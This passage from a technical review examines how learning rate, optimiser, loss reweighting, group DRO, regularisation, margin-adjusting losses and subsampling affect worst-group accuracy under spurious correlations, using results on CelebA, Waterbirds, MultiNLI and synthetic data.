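If the order of learning matters, the settings that control the early steps should matter too. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the learning rate. They trained most of their networks at a constant rate, without explicit penalties on the weights, until training accuracy reached 100%. In the Colored MNIST dataset, the label is the shape of a handwritten digit and the spurious attribute is its colour, which conflicts with the shape in 2.5% of training pictures. In Double MNIST, the spurious attribute is a second, brighter digit beside the first. Neither test set had the spurious correlation.

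Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training became unstable. Barsbey and colleagues list the lowest and highest accuracy over the range of rates for each network, averaged over at least three runs:

| Dataset and network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
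| Double MNIST, ResNet18 | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| Double MNIST, ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| CelebA, Swin Transformer (worst group) | 40.9% | 48.2% |

On Double MNIST, a ResNet50 scores 43 points lower than a ResNet18 when each uses its worst learning rate, but no lower when each uses its best. An experiment on model size that uses a single learning rate could therefore show a large drop or none. Barsbey and colleagues conclude that tuning the rate matters more as networks become more expressive, but their figures don't show a steady trend. On Colored MNIST, the larger Wide ResNet101 had a smaller range across learning rates than the ResNet50.

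The gain on CelebA is much smaller, about 13 more men classified correctly if the worst group is the 180 blond men. That experiment also used a pretrained network and a different optimiser. The paper describes gender as the core feature and hair colour as the spurious one, which reverses the usual task, so it is unclear which label the network predicted.

Barsbey and colleagues trace the effect to what happens just after the network learns the spurious attribute. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it misclassifies minority examples with high confidence. Suppose the minority share is 5%. At the balance point of 2.9, the margin at which both groups contribute equally, the minority supplies half of the total weight in the gradient. If a large step doubles the margin, the majority's contribution almost vanishes and the minority's share rises to 95%. The next steps push hard against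 the shortcut. The XOR simulations show a similar overshoot, after which the spurious weights shrink.

The networks in which minority examples had at some point dominated the loss most strongly were also the most accurate on the unbiased test data. This supports the mechanism, but a correlation across training runs does not establish the cause. Tuning other settings worked nearly as well as tuning the learning rate. With a ResNet18 on Colored MNIST, the best learning rate gave 92.2% accuracy, the best batch size 90.3% and the best momentum 91.2%. Smaller batches and higher momentum can act much like a higher learning rate, but a loss function that emphasises difficult examples also reached 91.8%.

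The choice of optimiser also matters. Vasudeva and colleagues compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. A feature with a weak gradient can then grow almost as fast as one with a strong one. They used pictures with a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle was the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. When they refitted only the last layer on balanced data, these figures rose to 71.0% and 84.7%, so even the SGD network had learned a good deal about the vehicles without using it. Adam also did better on the worst group in Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

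Claims about what neural networks do "by default" are therefore risky. Published ERM baselines depend on the learning rate and optimiser, and a new balancing method may look impressive because its baseline used a poor setting. A fair comparison uses an ERM model whose learning rate the researchers tuned just as carefully. However, no setting in these experiments removed the problem altogether, and 14.2% is still a very poor score.

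### Where the two explanations differ

Both explanations predict more reliance on the spurious attribute as the minority shrinks. In simple models, the cost of memorising the exceptions to a noiseless attribute and the remaining pull towards the core feature are both $4m(1-m)$. With unequal groups, both fall by 75% in Waterbirds but only 9% in CelebA, so neither explanation in its simple form accounts for networks that misclassify most blond men.

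The order-of-learning and minimum-norm explanations require different conditions. The XOR network learns the shortcut although it cannot gain from memorising, and only the order of learning can explain this. The minimum-norm argument is the better explanation for the 2020 simulation, where large models relied on the spurious features even though reweighting had removed the spurious attribute's initial advantage. Even without reweighting, the initial pull on each raw core feature would have been stronger than on each spurious one, by a ratio of 1 to 0.8.

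Early stopping should also distinguish the two explanations. If the network merely learns the core feature late, stopping early lowers accuracy on the worst group. If the harm comes from memorising, stopping before the network fits every example should raise it. The learning-rate study by Barsbey and colleagues has some evidence on timing. When they trained a ResNet18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and lowered the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, the network kept nearly all the benefit of the high rate if the reduction was complete by about step 1,000. On Colored MNIST, continuing well past 100% training accuracy hardly changed test accuracy at either high or low rates. Both results suggest that the early steps matter most, though training approaches the maximum-margin solution so slowly that these runs may have ended long before reaching it.

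*Don't blame Dataset Shift!* suggests that large learning rates help by keeping a network away from the maximum-margin solution and giving examples more uniform margins. This predicts that majority and minority losses should be closer together at high learning rates, but Barsbey and colleagues found that they were closer at low rates on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST.

Another useful test would be a spurious feature that is slow to learn. It should do little harm if the order of learning is what matters, but under the minimum-norm argument it could still do harm if using it lowers the norm. Qiu and colleagues found that a spurious parity almost as complex as the core one still delayed learning, but they did not test one more complex than the core. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) varied the difficulty of the core feature instead. With synthetic data, a harder core feature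 increased reliance on the spurious one, which fits both explanations. At a fixed difficulty, larger models relied on the spurious feature less, so extra capacity can also help a network learn the core feature.

The two processes probably act together. Under ERM, the network learns the attribute first, and the remaining gradient towards the core feature comes increasingly from minority examples. A network that can memorise those examples removes that gradient without learning the core feature. Reweighting may reverse this order. The blond men carry so much weight that a large network might memorise them first, after which the loss would barely penalise relying on gender. Recording when a reweighted network fits each group, and when it starts to rely on gender, would test this conjecture.

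## Reweighting the loss and group DRO

A developer who knows the group of every training example can keep all the data and change how much each example counts. Reweighting, the method used in the 2020 experiments, gives each example a fixed weight equal to one divided by its group's share of the training set. In CelebA, the weights are 2.3 for a non-blond woman, 2.4 for a non-blond man, 7.1 for a blond woman and 117 for a blond man, so an example from the smallest group counts 52 times as much as one from the largest.

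The reweighted loss estimates, up to a constant, the average loss in a population where all four groups are equally common. Gender doesn't predict hair colour in that population, so the best classifier for it requires the same evidence from the hair for women and men, unlike the best classifier under ERM.

The main drawback is the need for group labels. Wang and colleagues note in *ProME* that labelling every example is expensive or infeasible for large training sets.

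### Why the weights can stop mattering

Loss weights influence which examples a small model gets wrong, but a model that can fit every example doesn't have to trade errors on some for errors on others. On separable data, which a linear classifier can label without error, logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin classifier derived earlier, whatever positive weights the examples have.

Two training examples are enough to show how the weights lose their effect. Let a blond person have the feature value $x=1$ and a non-blond person $x=-1$, and let the model answer "blond" when $wx+b>0$. The blond example has a weight of 52. With the exponential loss, which the logistic loss resembles at large margins, the total is

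$$52\,e^{-(w+b)} + e^{-(w-b)}.$$

For any given $w$, the best $b$ is $\tfrac12\log 52$, or about 1.98, so the decision boundary is at $x=-1.98/w$. At $w=2$ the boundary is at −0.99, next to the non-blond example, and the model answers "blond" almost everywhere between the two examples. But training keeps increasing $w$, because that lowers the loss on both examples. At $w=100$ the boundary is at −0.02, almost at the midpoint, where it would be without weights.

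Multiplying the loss $e^{-\gamma}$ by 52 has the same effect as subtracting 3.95 from the margin $\gamma$, since $52\,e^{-\gamma}=e^{-(\gamma-3.95)}$. This shift stays fixed while the margins grow without limit.

This takes a long time, however, because gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction only logarithmically, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). An example's margin is about 6.9 when its loss has fallen to 0.001, and still only 13.8 when its loss is one millionth. A shift of 3.95 is not negligible compared with either margin, so training in practice may end while the loss weights still have some effect.

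### Weights in deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, provided early evidence that weights fade in deep networks too. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with weight ratios between the classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled "dog". After 1,000 epochs, the effect had disappeared for most ratios. On an average test picture, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the answer, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which probably raises it.)

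Cats and dogs are distinct, so a perfect classifier would give the same answers under any weights. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the experiment with 5% of the labels in each class flipped, which gives a picture of a cat a 5% chance of being labelled "dog". If examples labelled "dog" have a weight of 256 and those labelled "cat" have a weight of 1, the best weighted answer is "dog" even for a picture of a cat, because 0.05 × 256 = 12.8, which is more than 0.95. The network fitted the flipped labels instead, and the weights still made little difference.

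The effect of the loss weights began to fade long after training accuracy reached 100%. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but in a test on pairs of sentences, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to stabilise under the most extreme loss weights. An L2 penalty on large network weights restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. The loss weights still affected ResNets with batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of values inside the network, after 1,000 epochs. These experiments weighted classes rather than groups and involved no spurious attribute.

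Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained how the effect of example weights fades during training. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) extends the result to networks whose output quadruples when all their parameters double, such as simple two-layer ones. Giving examples positive weights also leaves the final margin problem unchanged in these networks, but it can change the path of training and, if the problem has several solutions, which one training reaches. The effect of the weights may therefore fade less completely in deep networks than in logistic regression.

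Reweighting can change the order in which a network learns, before the effect of the weights fades. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ordinary training, the network told the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With reweighting, it made balanced progress on both by step 70. In their simplified model, the distinction between the common digits has a signal $\sqrt{10}$ times as strong as the distinction between the rare ones, and the network learns it that many times faster. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size cancel this difference, but the final fit is the same with or without them.

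Weights also keep some effect when the model is too small to separate the data, though the usual ones may then be too weak. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a linear classifier for two classes with normally distributed features and squared loss. Let $\pi$ be the rare class's share of the data and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The two classes have equal error rates when the weight on the rare class is

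$$\tilde\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

The first term is the usual weight, which is 4 if the rare class makes up 20% of the data. The formula gives a weight of 5 when $\delta=0.1$, 7 when $\delta=0.2$ and 13 when $\delta=0.3$. The required weight grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 0.4, well before $\delta=1$, where the model could fit every target exactly. Fixed weights become less effective gradually as $\delta$ increases. Stromberg and colleagues saw the same trend when they refitted the last layer of a ResNet34 to predict straight hair in CelebA. The best weight was larger when they used fewer examples.

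### Weights that follow the loss

Reweighting treats small groups as the difficult ones, which is only a guess. Group DRO measures which groups are difficult during training. It minimises the loss of the worst group, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L_g$ is the average loss of group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Jumping from one worst group to the next can make training unstable, so their algorithm shifts the weights gradually:

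1. Pick a group $g$ at random, draw a training example from it and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$, an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's weight.

In practice, each step uses a batch of examples. Suppose every batch contains all four groups, $\eta_q$ is 0.01, and the loss stays at 1.0 for blond men and 0.1 for the other groups. The weight on blond men rises from 25% to 45% after 100 steps and to 97% after 500. If all the losses were a thousand times smaller, the same shift would take a thousand times as many steps. Group DRO therefore also has little effect once the model fits every example.

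Group DRO can put too much weight on one group. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification via KL-Regularised Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2026), which applies the method to lung scans, adds a penalty that keeps the group weights closer to equal. A very strong penalty makes the method equivalent to reweighting, not to ERM as the paper claims, because each group then counts equally whatever its size.

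If the loss is convex, meaning it has a single valley, some set of fixed weights gives the same model as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, which neural networks have, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues give an example with two data points, where the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6 but every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst loss of 1.0.

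They also compared the methods after tuning the L2 penalty and stopping time of each on validation data. These are the worst-group test accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Reweighting here meant drawing from every group equally often. On CelebA, group DRO correctly classified ten more of the 180 blond men than reweighting did, a lead of about one and a half standard errors. The lead is much clearer on MultiNLI because reweighting did slightly worse than ERM there, apparently by overemphasising a rare group at the expense of the others. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues later compared seven methods and found simple balancing competitive with group DRO.

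Group DRO adds less than 5% to the running time of an epoch, but it may need more epochs. Delzer and Bender tested it on small datasets, most with 800 training examples, and found that it generally corrected models more strongly than last-layer retraining. However, it took longer to converge, and on one dataset it lowered accuracy on the majority groups.

Group DRO does not protect against distribution shifts within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested models on minority groups that differed from those in training, for example with a different mix of bird species in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell for most methods. The paper's method, which also allows for shifts within each group, did better than group DRO.

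### What regularisation adds

The tuned results above depend heavily on regularisation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues also trained ResNet50s with the weak default L2 penalty until they fitted the training data, with a stronger penalty (1,000 times the default on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds), and with early stopping.

| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM, worst group, test | Group DRO, worst group, training | Group DRO, worst group, test | Group DRO, average, test |
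|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Weak | 41.1% | 100% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
| Waterbirds | Weak | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

With weak regularisation, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA, since both models fitted nearly every training image. On Waterbirds it did 17 points better, although it also reached 100% training accuracy. The paper reports that group DRO brought no improvement in this setting, which is true of CelebA but not of Waterbirds. The Waterbirds result suggests that changing weights during training can have a lasting effect even if the final training loss is close to zero.

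Regularisation without group weights made the worst group worse. A penalised ERM model cannot fit every training example, and its average loss is lowest when the errors fall mostly on the rare group. The regression example from the section on model size, in which a penalty created reliance on a correlated spurious variable, accounts for this. It also suggests why the penalty is safe with equal group weights, which remove the correlation and so make the spurious coefficient zero at any penalty. The penalty still limits memorising, so training losses stay above zero and the weights can affect the fit.

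In Appendix A.2 of their follow-up paper, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether a strong L2 penalty also helps large reweighted models. It greatly lowered their worst-group error on CelebA, Waterbirds and the synthetic data but raised their average error, and it made little difference to small models. Even with the strong penalty, a small model had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA and the synthetic data, but larger models seemed to do better on Waterbirds. With an even stronger penalty, larger models also did better on the synthetic data. The researchers did not vary the penalty this way on CelebA because each value would have needed its own learning rate.

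*STaR-DRO* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a variant of group DRO on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. A stronger penalty narrowed the range of validation losses across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. This reduced the spread by about a third, although the paper describes it as roughly halved.

A developer still has to find the right strength for the L2 penalty. Byrd and Lipton objected that this strength controls how much the example weights matter, but the reason for weighting the examples doesn't determine what it should be. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help BERT, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

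An L2 penalty also favours features with large variance, because they need only small weights. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show this for linear classifiers on a network's features in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. They remove this advantage by whitening the features, which makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Whitening needs no group labels, and it improved robustness both on its own and combined with other remedies.

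Even with regularisation, a model can generalise better to some groups than to others. For a Waterbirds model trained using group DRO with a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, which amounts to two more men classified correctly.

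### Losses that change the margin

Regularisation preserves the effect of the weights by keeping the model from fitting everything. Another approach lets the model fit everything but requires a larger margin for rare groups. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proposed this loss for an example with label $y$ (1 or −1), group $g$ and model score $f(x)$:

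$$\ell = \omega_g \log\!\left(1+e^{\iota_g}\,e^{-\Delta_g\, y f(x)}\right).$$

The ordinary weight is $\omega_g$, the constant $\iota_g$ shifts the score, and the factor $\Delta_g$ multiplies the margin. For linear models on separable data, Kini and colleagues prove that only $\Delta_g$ affects the final classifier. As the margin grows, the constant contributions of the weight and the shift become negligible, while the effect of $\Delta_g$ increases. In the limit, each group has to satisfy $y f(x) \ge 1/\Delta_g$ instead of $y f(x) \ge 1$, so rare groups need a smaller $\Delta_g$ than common groups.

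In the two-point example, a factor of ½ on the blond example's margin has this effect on the boundary, compared with a weight of 52:

| $w$ | Boundary with a weight of 52 | Boundary with a factor of ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.98 | +0.13 |
| 2 | −0.99 | −0.10 |
| 10 | −0.20 | −0.29 |
| 100 | −0.02 | −0.33 |
| Limit | 0 | −0.33 |

The factor permanently places the boundary twice as far from the blond example as from the non-blond one. But at $w=1$ the boundary is on the wrong side of the midpoint, because a small $\Delta_g$ initially reduces the gradient from the rare group. Kini and colleagues use the additive shift to counter this. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many pictures as the smallest, training accuracy after 200 epochs was about 93% with the factor alone and about 97% with the factor and the shift. After 300 epochs, the two methods had nearly the same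 accuracy averaged over classes.

Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analysed the loss on data with core and spurious features. They merged the four groups into one majority and one minority. When features vastly outnumber examples, each example's own noise supplies nearly all of its margin, so its influence on the solution is proportional to the margin $\kappa$ that the loss requires. The weights on the two kinds of feature are then roughly

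$$w_{\text{core}} \propto n_{\text{maj}}\kappa_{\text{maj}} + n_{\text{min}}\kappa_{\text{min}}, \qquad w_{\text{spu}} \propto n_{\text{maj}}\kappa_{\text{maj}} - n_{\text{min}}\kappa_{\text{min}}.$$

With 50 majority examples for each minority example and equal margins, the core and spurious weights are in the ratio 51 to 49. If both kinds of feature are equally strong, their contributions almost cancel on a new minority example. Requiring a minority margin 50 times as large as the majority margin brings the spurious weight to zero. This matches the setting in the paper's theorem, where $\Delta_g$ is proportional to group size.

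Behnia and colleagues prove that worst-group error then approaches zero as the number of features grows, provided that the core features are at least as strong as the spurious ones and the total signal grows fast enough. Without the factor, the error stays above a fixed level when the imbalance is extreme, whatever weights and shifts are used. The proof covers linear models with an exponential loss and requires the number of features to exceed the square of the number of examples. The paper's only experiment is a simulation with 200 training points.

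*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) gives a version for any number of classes that divides the differences between scores by the margin required for the correct class. It proves that gradient descent with small enough steps converges to a classifier with those margins. This result concerns rare classes rather than spurious attributes.

For photographs with a spurious attribute, Kini and colleagues tested their loss on Waterbirds. They set $\Delta_g$ to the group's size relative to the largest group, raised to the power 0.3. The required margin is then 3.5 times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land, although the second group is 62 times as big. They trained ResNet50s for 300 epochs and reported worst-group accuracy at the last one, averaged over ten runs:

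| Loss | Alone | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Additive shift | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| Multiplicative factor | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| Both | 76.7% | 78.9% |

The results fit the theory, since the factor helped and the shift alone did little. Kini and colleagues' loss still misclassified almost a quarter of the worst group, although they call it a cure for the poor results of overparameterised models. Group DRO with strong regularisation or early stopping reached 85% to 91% worst-group accuracy on the same dataset. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Kini and colleagues did not tune the exponent and deliberately trained to the end. A test on CelebA hair colour that tuned both methods equally would show whether a margin loss can replace regularisation or only helps developers who train without it.

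## Cutting the data down to equal groups

Subsampling is cruder than a penalty or a margin loss. The developer randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains with plain ERM on what remains. In CelebA the smallest group is the 1,387 blond men, so the new training set has 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 pictures, 3.4% of the original 162,770. It contains every blond man, 6% of the blond women and 2% of the non-blond people. Waterbirds shrinks to 4 × 56 = 224 pictures.

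Half the men and half the women in the reduced CelebA set are blond, so gender no longer predicts hair colour. Reweighting is meant to achieve the same balance, but the two methods have very different results in large models.

### Larger models stop doing harm

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet10s of different widths on the 5,548 pictures. They trained for 500 epochs instead of 50 because each epoch was much shorter. Larger networks now had lower test error on average and on the worst group. The same happened on Waterbirds and the synthetic data.

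| CelebA model | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, reweighted | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large network, subsampled | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| Large network, ERM | 4.6% | over 50% |

The large subsampled network misclassified 27 of the 180 blond men, while the small reweighted network misclassified 46. That difference is about two and a half standard errors, so it is fairly reliable. The difference from the large reweighted networks is much clearer, since they misclassified more than 108.

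Subsampling also needs less tuning. Sagawa and colleagues found that, on Waterbirds and the synthetic data, large reweighted models did well on the worst group only with the right L2 penalty, while large subsampled models did reasonably well at most penalty strengths from one billionth to 100.

### Why deleting points works when weighting them does not

Loss weights eventually stop affecting a model that can fit every example, because the model must still fit a heavily down-weighted picture of a non-blond woman with the same margin as a picture of a blond man. Deleting the woman's picture from the training data removes that requirement.

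The idealised calculation from the section on memorising can quantify this for a dataset of 3,000 points, of which 300 break the correlation. It measures how much the model has to memorise by summing the squared shortfalls that memorising must cover.

| Training set | Cost, spurious feature only | Cost, core feature only | Minority test error, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 points, any loss weights | 1,080 | 1,386 | 58% |
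| 600 points, balanced | 600 | 277 | 16% |

Subsampling cuts the core feature's penalty by 80%, because that feature is noisy in every group and its penalty is proportional to the number of points. The spurious feature's penalty falls much less, because minority points account for 972 of the 1,080 and subsampling keeps all of them. The core feature therefore ends up with the lower penalty.

In a simulated example, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that a model trained on a balanced subsample relied on the core feature. Reweighting also worked, but only if they carefully chose when to stop training, because worst-group accuracy fell as training went on.

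### Seven methods with the same tuning budget

The 2020 experiments compared subsampling with reweighting under fixed settings. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues gave seven methods an equal chance to find good settings. They used pretrained ResNet50s for the two image datasets and pretrained BERT models for the two text datasets. For each method and dataset they drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay (an L2 penalty), batch size and any extra settings, and ran each combination five times, which makes 7,000 training runs. They then picked the combination and epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. These are the worst-group test accuracies:

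| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
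| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Reweighting here means drawing rare examples more often. Just Train Twice repeats the examples that a first, briefly trained model got wrong.

The methods that use group labels in training differ very little on CelebA, where group DRO correctly classifies about two more blond men than subsampling does. Group DRO has the best overall average only because of MultiNLI. Without that dataset, subsampling would lead by 82.2% to 81.3%.

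The MultiNLI exception is large, at more than eight points. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic for a mild correlation. Only 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling cuts the set from 206,175 pairs to 9,126 and raises the share with a negation word to one half. Reweighting keeps all the pairs, but its best run stopped after two epochs, which the researchers argue limits the model similarly. Group DRO adjusts group weights according to their losses, so it can avoid giving the difficult groups more weight than they need.

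#### What each method needs

They also repeated the selection under two restrictions. One allowed only weak regularisation, with the lowest weight decay and no early stopping. The other removed the group labels from the validation set, so that they had to choose models by average accuracy. The accuracies are averages over the four datasets:

| Method | Full tuning | Weak regularisation | No group labels in validation | Minutes per epoch |
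|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 64.1% | 57.9% | 39 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 66.4% | 61.2% | 33 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 77.3% | 68.4% | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% | 65.6% | 39 |

With weak regularisation, subsampling loses 1.5 points and the other three lose between 9 and 12. This is the best evidence that the 2020 finding extends to large pretrained networks. It also matches the accuracy curves during training, where reweighting and group DRO peaked early and then declined, while subsampling stayed fairly stable.

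Every method does worse without group labels in the validation set. ERM with those labels (73.5%) beats subsampling without them (68.4%), even though subsampling uses group labels for the whole training set. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for choosing a model. This helps developers who can label only some of their data, because a validation set can be much smaller than the training set. CelebA's is about an eighth of the size.

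The speed advantage of subsampling depends on the dataset, because a smaller training set has shorter epochs but may need more of them. On CelebA, the best subsampled run processed about 45,000 pictures in total, while the best group DRO run processed about 2.5 million. On Waterbirds, subsampling processed about 39,000 pictures (175 epochs of 224), more than the 29,000 that group DRO processed in six epochs.

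#### The strong ERM baseline

ERM's 79.7% on CelebA is surprising, because the ERM networks of 2020 misclassified more than half of the blond men. Those were ResNet10s trained from random weights with a weak penalty, and their scores were averaged over the last ten of 50 epochs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet50, searched over the settings and kept the best epoch. They relied on the blond men in the validation set to choose the settings and epoch, so this version of ERM uses group labels, though not in the loss.

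The strength of the penalty cannot explain the gap by itself. Their best ERM run used a weight decay of 0.1, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues got only 37.8% from a ResNet50 with the same penalty. Tuning on validation data cannot explain the gap by itself either, since Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues did some of that too and reached 47.8%. The wider search over learning rates and batch sizes probably accounts for much of the rest. Whatever the cause, subsampling's lead over ERM on CelebA shrinks to 5.9 points, or eleven men, only about one and a half standard errors.

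#### When the reweighted run stops

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues give inconsistent numbers for one of their arguments. They suggest that reweighting with early stopping amounts to subsampling, because training covers all the rare examples long before it covers all the common ones. They write that the best reweighted CelebA run stops after three epochs, having covered 44% of the majority examples, but their table of best settings lists 6.2 epochs for the same run.

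The 44% matches neither figure. If an epoch is 162,770 draws, half of them from the 138,503 non-blond pictures, then the share of those pictures drawn at least once is $1-e^{-81{,}385/138{,}503}$, or 44%, after one epoch, 83% after three and 97% after 6.2. If the table is right, the best reweighted network was trained on nearly all the data, and its good score does not come from leaving out most of the majority.

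### When discarding data should help

More data normally improves a classifier, so subsampling can help only under particular conditions. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) look for these conditions in the tails of the data distribution, that is, in how far the most extreme examples lie from the mean. They study maximum-margin linear classifiers, whose boundary lies halfway between the nearest points of the two classes.

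Suppose two classes are normally distributed along one feature, with means of −3.5 and 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The most extreme of 100 examples typically lies about 2.3 standard deviations from the mean, and the most extreme of 10,000 about 3.7. With 10,000 examples in the common class and 100 in the rare one, the boundary therefore moves about 0.7 towards the rare class. This gives an error rate on the rare class of about 0.25%, compared with 0.02% for a boundary in the middle. Deleting 9,900 common examples brings the boundary back close to the middle.

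If the features are uniformly distributed, the extremes of both classes lie near the fixed ends of their ranges, however many examples there are. The boundary is then already in the right place, and deleting data can make it less precise.

With a spurious attribute, unequal tails tilt the boundary instead of shifting it. Let $\psi$ be the distance, in standard deviations, that the attribute moves an example. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the classifier tends towards one that uses the attribute if the extremes of the majority groups reach further than those of the minority groups by at least $2\psi$ plus some smaller terms. They also prove that subsampling gives a lower worst-group error in this case.

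For groups of 10,000 and 100 examples, the extremes differ by about 1.4, so this condition limits $\psi$ to at most 0.7. The resulting classifier weights the two features in proportion to how far they move an example. If the label moves it by 3.5, the attribute gets at most a fifth of the core feature's weight, and the minority error rises only from 0.02% to 0.05%. In this low-dimensional form, the bias is far too weak to explain networks that misclassify most blond men.

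The paper's abstract misleadingly attributes the benefit of discarding data to heavy tails. The theorems show that discarding data helps for light-tailed distributions such as the normal, but not for bounded ones such as the uniform. They don't cover distributions that are heavy-tailed in the usual sense.

On real data, Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced a ResNet50's features to the four combinations of features that carry about 99% of the variance. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40% with ERM and 83% when they fitted a linear layer to balanced data. With all 2,048 features, accuracy was 36% and 83%. The network had trained on the full dataset in every case, so this comparison tests balancing only at the last layer. Histograms of the strongest Waterbirds feature do not look uniform, which fits the theory but is weak evidence that tails are the cause.

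### A limit on what any method can do

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask how much majority data could help even the best possible method. They measure excess risk, which is how far a method's error rate exceeds the ideal classifier's, on test data in which both groups are equally common. The minimax excess risk is the best method's excess risk on the distribution that is hardest for it.

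They begin with a rare class and a common class, one feature between 0 and 1, and class densities that cannot change faster than a fixed rate (a Lipschitz condition). For any method at all, they prove that

$$\text{minimax excess risk} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{600\, n_{\min}^{1/3}},$$

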